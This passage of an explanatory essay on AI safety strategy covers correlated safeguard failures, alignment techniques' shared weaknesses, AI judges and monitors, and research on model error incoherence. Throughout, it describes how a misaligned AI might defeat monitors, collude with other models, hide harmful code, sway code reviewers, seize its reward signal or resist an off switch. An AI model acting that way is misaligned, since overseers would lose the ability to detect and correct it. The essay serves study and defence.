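Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable. In a separate calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done now would attract more work later, and work on the late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth was between the two results.

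His colleagues' estimates differed so much that the answer could easily change. Combining the lowest estimate for each factor would make work on the late arrival about eight times as valuable as work on the early one, while combining the highest would make work on the early one about 150 times as valuable. Still, the calculation shows why a funder might reasonably prepare for something unlikely, since few other people will have had time to prepare if it happens.

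AI may also do some of the remaining safety research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do best on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. Human researchers therefore have a comparative advantage in work that needs judgement, such as deciding what to test, though the gap may close. A funder might pay people to do that work now and leave some of the coding for AI to do later.

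#### Too little time for the best plan

Running out of time has much the same effect as having a smaller budget. Suppose there is only time for four of the ten units of work. With diminishing returns, all four should go to misaligned goals, which would leave a total risk of 8.3%, compared with 9.2% for an equal split. But if work on misaligned goals achieves nothing below eight units, putting four units into it would leave the risk at 13.6%, while putting them into other areas would lower it to 11.6%.

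Someone who believes in such a threshold could still decide that the money is best spent on slowing AI development. If a campaign to do that allowed time for the missing four units, alignment could reach the threshold and the total risk could fall to 5.0%. A person could therefore spend the next unit on politics instead of alignment research precisely because they regard misaligned goals as by far the greatest danger.

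## Do several layers of protection fail independently?

Supporters of a broad portfolio rely on defence in depth, where one layer of protection may catch what another misses. For example, a monitor may catch an AI system whose training gave it the wrong goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to fighting an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works every time but which together can reduce the risk substantially. It recommends layers that are independent as well as overlapping, and warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own.

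The Swiss cheese picture of such safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error* (2000), each safeguard is a slice whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people on the spot. Others come from what Reason calls latent conditions, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, which managers or designers may have created years earlier.

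The holes in one slice may be related to the holes in the next, though the picture can suggest otherwise. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, explains why with an example from surgery. To avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, hospital staff label the X-rays, the surgeon marks the correct side when first meeting the patient, and the team checks the mark against the records in the operating room. An emergency is a common cause that may make all three checks fail. A hurried technologist may mislabel the X-ray, and the surgeon may first see the patient unconscious on the operating table.

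The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 had a common cause too. The reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but then a tsunami flooded the diesel generators, some of the backup batteries and the systems operators needed to monitor the reactors. Three reactors melted down. In *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Gil describes another shared weakness: the plant's operators, the regulators and the government had all assumed that such a severe accident was unthinkable. In recommendations reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the agency still supported defence in depth and asked for layers so independent and diverse that one hazard couldn't threaten them all at once.

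Common causes of failure are hard to rule out by testing. When one part of a nuclear plant fails, its operators often test the duplicates, find that they work and conclude that the fault was isolated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejects this reasoning in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018). If poor maintenance caused the first failure, it may still cause the duplicates to fail later.

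### How one shared cause changes the odds

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is ten times the single safeguard's failure rate.

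Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there are three safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If they were independent, all three would fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. But suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause defeats all three:

- The common cause contributes 5 percentage points to the chance of joint failure.
- In the other 95% of cases, each safeguard fails often enough to bring its total to 10%. That means it fails in 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, of them.
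- All three therefore fail for separate reasons in 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.01%, of cases.

The total is about 5%, roughly fifty times the figure for independent safeguards. Someone who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10% failure rate in both cases and could easily miss the difference.

The chance of joint failure would stay at 5% even if we added seven more safeguards with the same weakness, or if the original three worked perfectly whenever the common cause was absent. Halving how often the common cause arises would roughly halve that chance.

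### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. They considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what it costs, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deceptive alignment appears early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
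- Narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began behaving badly in unrelated conversations.
- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one.
- A system behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

The counts below come from their summary table:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
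|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI model does the rating, using principles that people wrote | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a human judge picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
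| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. By this scoring, a developer that already uses human feedback would gain no protection by adding the other two, because both fail under every condition where human feedback fails.

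Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than an ordinary model for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than competing companies to take on such methods.

Representation engineering is fairly cheap and has only two weaknesses in the table. Dung and Mai are particularly interested in combining it with debate. At least one of the two techniques would hold up under every condition except the last, in which good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations. But nobody knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could combine the two.

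Dung and Mai judged each technique by reasoning about it and didn't measure how often any two fail together. A mark in the table means there is a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 2% or 90%.

The table may also exaggerate how much the cheap techniques overlap, because it treats extreme capabilities and sudden jumps in capability as one condition. Dung and Mai expect human feedback to fail when people can no longer tell whether a model's answers are good. They worry that AI feedback could fail because a model might suddenly become much more capable than the one rating it. If progress were steady, AI feedback might keep working after human feedback had failed.

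The table and the text are inconsistent in places. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Capability jumps are described as a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text but marked as unclear in the table. For representation engineering, the closing discussion omits the weakness in new situations that the table and the earlier analysis include. Small differences in the counts are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between the less exposed techniques.

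The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and institutions, which make up much of a broad portfolio. Dung and Mai call these promising because they differ from the techniques in the table. Their results are more useful for dividing money among alignment projects than for deciding what share of a budget should go to alignment.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared failures in some simpler settings. An AI agent can delete a company's database in one step, so companies often check each action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such checks on 560 actions they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If the judges had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did.

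Pairing one of the judges with a list of fixed rules worked much better. The list alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. The rules may miss different actions than the judges do because they look for patterns in the text and don't use a language model. However, Yang couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from similar reasoning and how much from some actions being hard to judge. Nobody in the study adapted their attacks to get past the checks.

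Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Different people also make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.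 Many programs contained the same geometrical error, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. Voting did much less to correct the shared error, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

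Models' mistakes may overlap more as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for using AI to supervise AI, because people will probably rely on AI supervisors most when models are too capable for people to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same danger in software development. If one model writes a program and related models defend and test it, all three may miss the same flaw.

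### When the AI is the common cause

Supporters of a broad portfolio expect training to fail for different reasons than robustness, monitoring and institutions do. Training may go wrong because people rated a model's answers incorrectly. A monitor may have a software bug, and a regulator may have too few staff. There's no obvious reason for these problems to occur together.

Supporters of a concentrated focus reply that a capable system with the wrong goals would itself be the common cause of failure, because it could work out how to defeat the other safeguards. It would then exploit the bug in the monitor and the shortage of regulators at the same time.

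The two sides can agree on how reliable each safeguard is on average and still disagree widely about the overall risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces a system with the wrong goals, and that a monitor and a set of security controls each fail 10% of the time in ordinary use. If those failure rates stay the same when the system has the wrong goals, the chance that all three layers fail is 0.1%. If a system with the wrong goals can get past the monitor and the controls 90% of the time each, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%.

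The disagreement is therefore about how well the other safeguards work once training has failed. A monitor's record with well-behaved models is weak evidence about this, for much the same reason that a working duplicate component doesn't reassure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

*Safety Cases* (2024) suggests how a developer might argue for the safety of a system in which three AI models would all have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. The developer would measure how often each model misbehaves and show that unrelated lapses are unlikely to coincide. It would then list everything that could make the models misbehave together and argue that each cause is unlikely. For example, the agent might cooperate with the models watching it, or find one trick that fools them all. The list would omit any shared cause that no one had thought of.

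Google DeepMind's plan, set out by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, tries to deal with the problem directly through two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well. The second is control, which assumes the first may have failed and treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, with measures such as monitoring and limits on what it can access. Like Yudkowsky, Shah and colleagues warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because this could make the two layers fail together.

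The plan covers only systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it assumes that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about systems far beyond that level. Monitoring could be a fairly independent safeguard for the systems the plan covers but nearly worthless for much more capable ones, so the two sides may partly be describing different stages of AI development.

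Monitoring may not remain dependable even at the earlier stage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models, the most capable available, are becoming harder to monitor. A funder could take this as a reason to rely less on monitoring or to pay for more research on preserving it.

Pressure to release a model quickly, like a misaligned system, can be a common cause of failure across several layers. A company in a race may shorten safety training, skimp on monitoring and postpone security work all at once. Reason notes that the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another, with no adversary involved. Research on goals wouldn't remove this kind of common cause, but an outside regulator might if it didn't share the company's assumptions.

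### Choosing the next safeguard

Suppose someone wants to add a fourth safeguard to the three in the earlier example, which all fail together about 5% of the time. One candidate fails only 10% of the time but has the same weakness as the others, so adding it would leave the risk at about 5%. Another fails 40% of the time, but the common cause doesn't affect it. Adding this one would lower the risk to about 2%, even though it fails four times as often as the first. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less.

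In Yang's study, adding rules for cloud computing to a rule list cut the list's own misses by at least a fifth. But the longer list caught no additional actions that a panel of three AI judges had missed. Judging the new rules by the list's own score would have overestimated what they added to the panel.

A safeguard that fails independently of the others adds protection only if it also catches dangerous actions. Yang also tried a much cruder list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Across four panels of three AI judges, this list caught nine actions that the judges had failed to stop, while the full rule list caught 86.

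Developers can make some safeguards more independent without inventing new ones. Shah and colleagues recommend having one group build a safeguard and another test it by attacking it, because separate groups are less likely to have the same blind spots.

Safeguards can fail together even when there are many of them and they come from different areas. A funder could pay for robustness, monitoring and cyberdefence, and later discover that all three projects depend on the same language model. Another funder might support only a new training method and a simple hardware limit on what an AI system can connect to. The second portfolio covers fewer areas, but one blind spot in a language model would be less likely to defeat all of it.

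## Should AI failure be modelled as an accident or as an adversary?

A safeguard's failure rate depends on whether anything is trying to defeat it. A lock that opens once in ten thousand knocks is good enough in a storm, but not against a burglar who can keep knocking. Safety engineers mostly study accidents, in which harm comes from faults, interactions between parts, and pressures on the people who run the system, whereas security engineers mostly study adversaries, who look for the weakest point and attack it.

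*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety and security research grew apart. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a separate programme for that. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security, so countries could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different ideas of whether it covers attacks.

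### Accidents without a broken part

The hazard-centred model treats risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* matches alignment to hazard, monitoring to exposure and robustness to vulnerability. A longer version of the formula divides the result by people's ability to cope. A town can rebuild after a fire, but people who lost control of a very powerful AI system might have no way to recover, in which case their ability to cope would be zero and the risk infinite. The accident model can therefore treat irreversible failures as a special case, much as Yudkowsky does, without assuming that anyone intends harm.

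The formula doesn't cover how parts of a system interact. Leveson, who ran the missile-defence programming experiment with Knight, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a machine, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when the controls don't keep the process within safe limits. For example, an air-defence crew might shoot down a friendly aircraft they believe is hostile, even if the radar, the missile and the crew all worked as intended.

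In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI and point out that it can also cover security. The crew's mistake could come from a lost identification signal or from an enemy's trick, and a second way of identifying aircraft would help in both cases. But an enemy, unlike a lost signal, may also look for a trick that defeats both methods. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of their analysis and call it an open question whether the approach would work for AGI.

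### When something looks for the gap

Suppose a detector misses one dangerous action in a thousand. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call this "three nines" of reliability, because it catches 99.9% of them. If a system produces 20 dangerous actions a year by accident, the detector will miss one about every 50 years.

An opponent can keep trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table compares this detector with a better one that misses only one input in ten thousand:

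| Attempts | Detector that misses 1 in 1,000 | Detector that misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The extra nine makes missed accidents ten times rarer. It also means an opponent needs ten times as many attempts, but these may take only a few more minutes of computing. Real opponents usually need fewer attempts than these figures imply, because they learn from failed attempts and reuse successful ones. Qi and colleagues note that if a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident, an attacker who controls its trigger could cause it every time.

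Which detector is better can therefore depend on the model. Suppose the first detector's misses are unpredictable, while the second misses an input only when it contains a particular phrase. The second misses a tenth as many accidents, but an opponent who discovers the phrase can get past it every time, while the first still stops 99.9% of attempts. Designers who expect accidents try to minimise the average loss over the inputs they are likely to see, whereas those who expect an adversary try to minimise the greatest loss any input could cause.

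However, the attacker's advantage depends on being able to make many attempts. If the first alarm leads the company to close the attacker's account, the attacker may get only one attempt, with a 0.1% chance of success. But an attacker who steals a copy of the detector can practise in private and then use only an attack that works. Keeping the detector secret and responding quickly to alarms could therefore reduce the risk more than raising the detection rate from 99.9% to 99.99%.

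People also disagree about how to interpret a successful attack. Critics of research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) say a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has still failed, and learning to protect safeguards now will help when models can give better instructions. The critics may be right about the immediate harm, but developers who wait until the answers are dangerous will have less time to fix the problem.

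### Who is the adversary?

Researchers who talk about adversaries don't all mean the same one. Shah and colleagues group risks partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse it's the user, and in misalignment it's the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes have no adversary, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

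Another possible adversary is an AI trained against a learned measure, such as the scoring models that Woodside and Hendrycks want to make harder to exploit. Its training rewards it for finding the measure's errors, so it can be an adversary without being hostile to anyone.

The number of attempts varies greatly between these adversaries:

| Adversary | What it might do | How many attempts it might get |
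|---|---|---|
| A person | Rewrite a request until the detector lets it through | A few if the company closes accounts, but any number with a stolen copy |
| An AI trained against a learned measure | Find actions that the measure scores too highly | Millions, which the developers may not recognise as attacks |
| The AI that people are trying to safeguard | Hide harmful code from its monitor | Perhaps only one, planned in advance |

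In a million training attempts, a model would encounter a one-in-a-thousand gap in its monitoring about a thousand times. But a capable AI that understood its monitor might make no failed attempts, so its record would look perfect until it acted.

Woodside and Hendrycks mention an objection to using one AI as a check on another: if both were intelligent enough to reason about each other, they would collude, and making one robust against the other would achieve nothing. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on how AI safety resembles computer security, likewise warns against schemes that rely on superintelligences being unable to cooperate. The objection is serious for plans in which one powerful agent guards another, but less so when the check is a simple scoring model, which may have no goals that collusion would serve.

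The choice between modelling AI failure as an accident and modelling it as an adversary doesn't correspond to the choice between a broad portfolio and a concentrated focus. Adversarial robustness belongs to the broad portfolio, although it depends on the adversary model. The case for a concentrated focus starts with an accident, in which developers unintentionally give a system the wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues counted harm from a wrong objective as an accident. But the accident may produce an adversary, and two funders who both feared a hostile AI could disagree about whether to pay for better defences against it or for research that might stop anyone from creating it.

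Shah and colleagues do give funders a reason to spend less on ordinary mistakes. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because testing and other standard precautions should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. This is plausible for an isolated mistake such as the overloaded power line, but less so for mistakes that weaken a safeguard, since those may go unnoticed until an adversary exploits them.

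### The security mindset

Security experts habitually look for ways to abuse things. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier recalls opening a children's ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but what interested Schneier more was that the company would send live ants to any address a customer gave.

Yudkowsky thinks this habit is only half of what good security requires. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, calls this half "ordinary paranoia" and uses stored passwords to explain the other half. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key. Hiding more keys may not help, because a bug that exposes one may well expose them all. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard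 to reverse. The computer can then check a password without keeping a copy that could be stolen, so the programmer no longer has to assume that an attacker won't find the key.

The dialogue also says that the danger comes more from search than from hostility. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A billion random inputs per second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might find one deliberately. An AI searching for the best way to achieve its goal could also find one without being hostile.

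*AI safety mindset* gives two examples of searches that end badly:

- Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. But it would score higher by creating encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key, since data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

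Yudkowsky advises against ever running a search that will hurt you if it succeeds. For example, if a laboratory worries that an AI could improve itself dangerously overnight, making the AI pause for approval after a set amount of improvement is safer than relying on an estimate of how fast it is likely to improve. Similarly, developers can let an AI use only methods they have approved, instead of any method they haven't forbidden, so that their safety doesn't depend on spotting a new danger in time.

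Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* applies this to the relationship between an AI and its operators. Anyone who proposes a safety measure should immediately ask how to keep the measure from setting them against each other. For an off switch, designers should first think about how to build an agent that doesn't mind people pressing it. They can still guard the switch, but only as a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor.

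Yudkowsky uses the adversary model to argue against relying on defences. If people might lose a contest with a superintelligence, they should try to avoid creating one. This is a strong argument for research on goals, but it doesn't give researchers a method. The password solution works because programmers already have functions that are very hard to reverse. They have nothing comparable for an AI's goals, as MIRI's unsuccessful work on shutdown shows. Until they do, a company that runs AI agents needs defences, even though they might fail.

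Security thinking also gives reason for caution about adding many safeguards. In 1926, the designers of Germany's Enigma cipher machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated but easier to break, because it could never encode a letter as itself. In MIRI's dialogue, extra layers are still acceptable as a backup, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to exploit.

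Very strict standards can also make sense without an adversary. *AI safety mindset* says that NASA wouldn't accept a space probe whose software crashed when seven planets lined up, even if the planets would never do so during the mission. NASA is strict because it often gets only one chance, whereas the makers of a word processor can reasonably wait for a customer to complain. A funder who believes that a failure of advanced AI would be irreversible therefore has a reason to demand NASA's standards even for preventing ordinary accidents.

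### One coding agent, different remedies

Suppose an AI company lets a coding agent change its software and run commands on its servers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an imaginary company of this kind, based on what real developers have published. They assumed that it already had automated monitoring, human review of code, limits on access and some sealed-off environments for running agents. They still found several ways to lose control without anyone attacking the company:

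- **Warnings arrive late.** The monitor examines each session after it ends, so staff may already have accepted the code. If they decide to stop the agent, getting approval may take too long.
- **Controls loosen together.** Staff grant exceptions to the rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken control.
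- **A new model arrives overnight.** The company upgrades the agent but leaves the monitor adjusted to the old one.
- **The agent influences its reviewers.** It supplies an explanation with its code, and even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation without judging the code independently.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** After many months, staff judge new code against older code and tests that the agent also wrote.

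The remedies are mostly organisational. The company could track how long staff take to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are still in force. It could also make someone responsible for restricting the agent. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for expanding an agent's deployment but none for reducing it. They point out that companies may have such a person without saying so.

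Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions, so they don't know whether these problems occur in practice. The method they used to find every listed problem except slow approvals also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it can't predict what an agent would do if it were trying to evade its monitor.

A security team would start with that possibility, or with an outsider who hides instructions in a file the agent reads. It would give the agent only the permissions it needs for its current task, block any command that isn't on an approved list, and stop the agent from changing the monitor. It would also hire people to attack these safeguards. Shah and colleagues recommend giving these testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than they do.

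This team could easily overlook tired reviewers and slow approvals, and it might dismiss simple measures that a determined adversary could get around. Requiring the agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes a database might not stop a hostile agent, but it could prevent many accidental deletions. Qi and colleagues cite similar evidence from image recognition, where a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a model considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption.

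The opposite mistake is common too. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times but "security" only five times, never in a discussion of AI security problems. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the safety risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cyberattacks.

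Someone who followed Yudkowsky's principle would try to build an agent that wouldn't misuse the servers even with full access to them. That would protect against a hostile agent better than any monitor could. But it wouldn't stop a thief with an employee's password, and a well-meaning agent could still delete the wrong database.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends teams that include both safety engineers and cybersecurity experts, and the deleted alarms show why this could help. A safety engineer might notice that staff were deleting alarms, but could easily agree that an alarm that had never gone off was unnecessary. A security expert would ask whether the agent had been avoiding it.

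## Are models' errors inconsistent, or do they serve a wrong goal?

If a coding agent deletes the wrong database every time it gets the same job, its training has probably taught it something wrong, perhaps a wrong goal. If it does so once in thirty tries and makes unrelated mistakes in a few others, its errors seem to fit the accident model better than the adversary model.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common and how the balance changes as models improve. Their research, done in an Anthropic fellowship programme in the summer of 2025, concluded that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If that's right, it weakens one of the main reasons for a concentrated focus on misaligned goals.

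### Two parts of an error

The measurement starts from a standard formula in statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers change when it tries the same task again. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error and call the result incoherence, or error-incoherence in later versions of the paper. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is right.

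Here are two imaginary models. The last column shows what would happen if someone averaged ten independent tries, which divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias alone:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.246 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.014 |

Model B counts as much less coherent than model A, although both parts of its error are smaller. Its error is also easier to reduce, since averaging removes 72% of it but only 18% of A's. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of science questions. They add that averaging is often impractical for agents. Some of an agent's actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone by averaging over other attempts.

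Rare failures also count mostly as variance, whatever causes them. Suppose an agent's code fails a test in 10 runs out of 100. If a pass is 1 and a failure is 0, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. It would be 0.9 whether the ten failures were unrelated blunders or identical acts of sabotage.

### Longer tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They collected at least 30 samples for each question, on three kinds of task:

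- **Science and general knowledge.** The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU. The more advanced models could give a probability for each option, which let them express doubt.
- **Software.** Agents tried to fix 500 real problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and the researchers recorded which tests the resulting code passed.
- **Safety.** The models said how they would react to situations such as being switched off. In one version they answered in their own words. Bias has no clear meaning there, so the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured only how much these varied.

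The clearest result is that models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and frontier models the researchers measured. In an extreme case, when asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. The researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was similar, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller, opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

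*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison of halves. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and is weak evidence about the models. The experiment can't rule this out. Either way, a company that gives agents long jobs should expect scattered errors, but a pattern that comes from exam questions would be a poor basis for predicting how a much more capable system would fail.

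*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports related evidence from agents in 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs at the same task tended to follow a similar path of tool use. When an agent sometimes completed a task and sometimes failed it, the failed runs drifted gradually from this path, and no single early mistake explained them. When an agent always failed a task, it consistently took the wrong path, which the study attributes to a lack of ability.

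### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise.

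The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that finds the lowest point of a valley-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. Each model learned to predict the next step, then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues think this suggests that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

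Their third piece of evidence is an older survey of 15 people. Four of them listed AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, five others ranked the 60 entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM complained on the forum LessWrong that the paper emphasised its results selectively, since coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that two of the three main settings showed a robust link between greater intelligence and less coherent errors. But those two were the survey and the imitation optimiser, and the only setting that tested language models gave mixed results. The evidence therefore supports the claim that making models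 larger won't reliably make their errors consistent, but not the stronger, general claim that smarter models make less consistent errors.

Another commenter found the idea ridiculous, because AI companies are competing to build agents that stay on task for longer. The idea is compatible with such agents, since model B would finish many more long tasks than model A, but its remaining failures would be more scattered.

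### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones are inconsistent too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, they averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%.

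These five models solved every group when they had several chances, so they mostly had the necessary ability but did not use it consistently. Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes has only about a 54% chance of completing 20 steps.

The scores overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. About 73% of the wrong answers also involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. And the test doesn't separate bias from variance, so a model that misses a question in one try out of four might be making the same mistake each time it fails.

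### Can the measure detect a wrong goal?

RobertM mainly objects that a model's error-incoherence is little evidence of whether it pursues goals. In one of RobertM's examples, a very capable model makes tiny errors, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It scores as extremely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't work against people's interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

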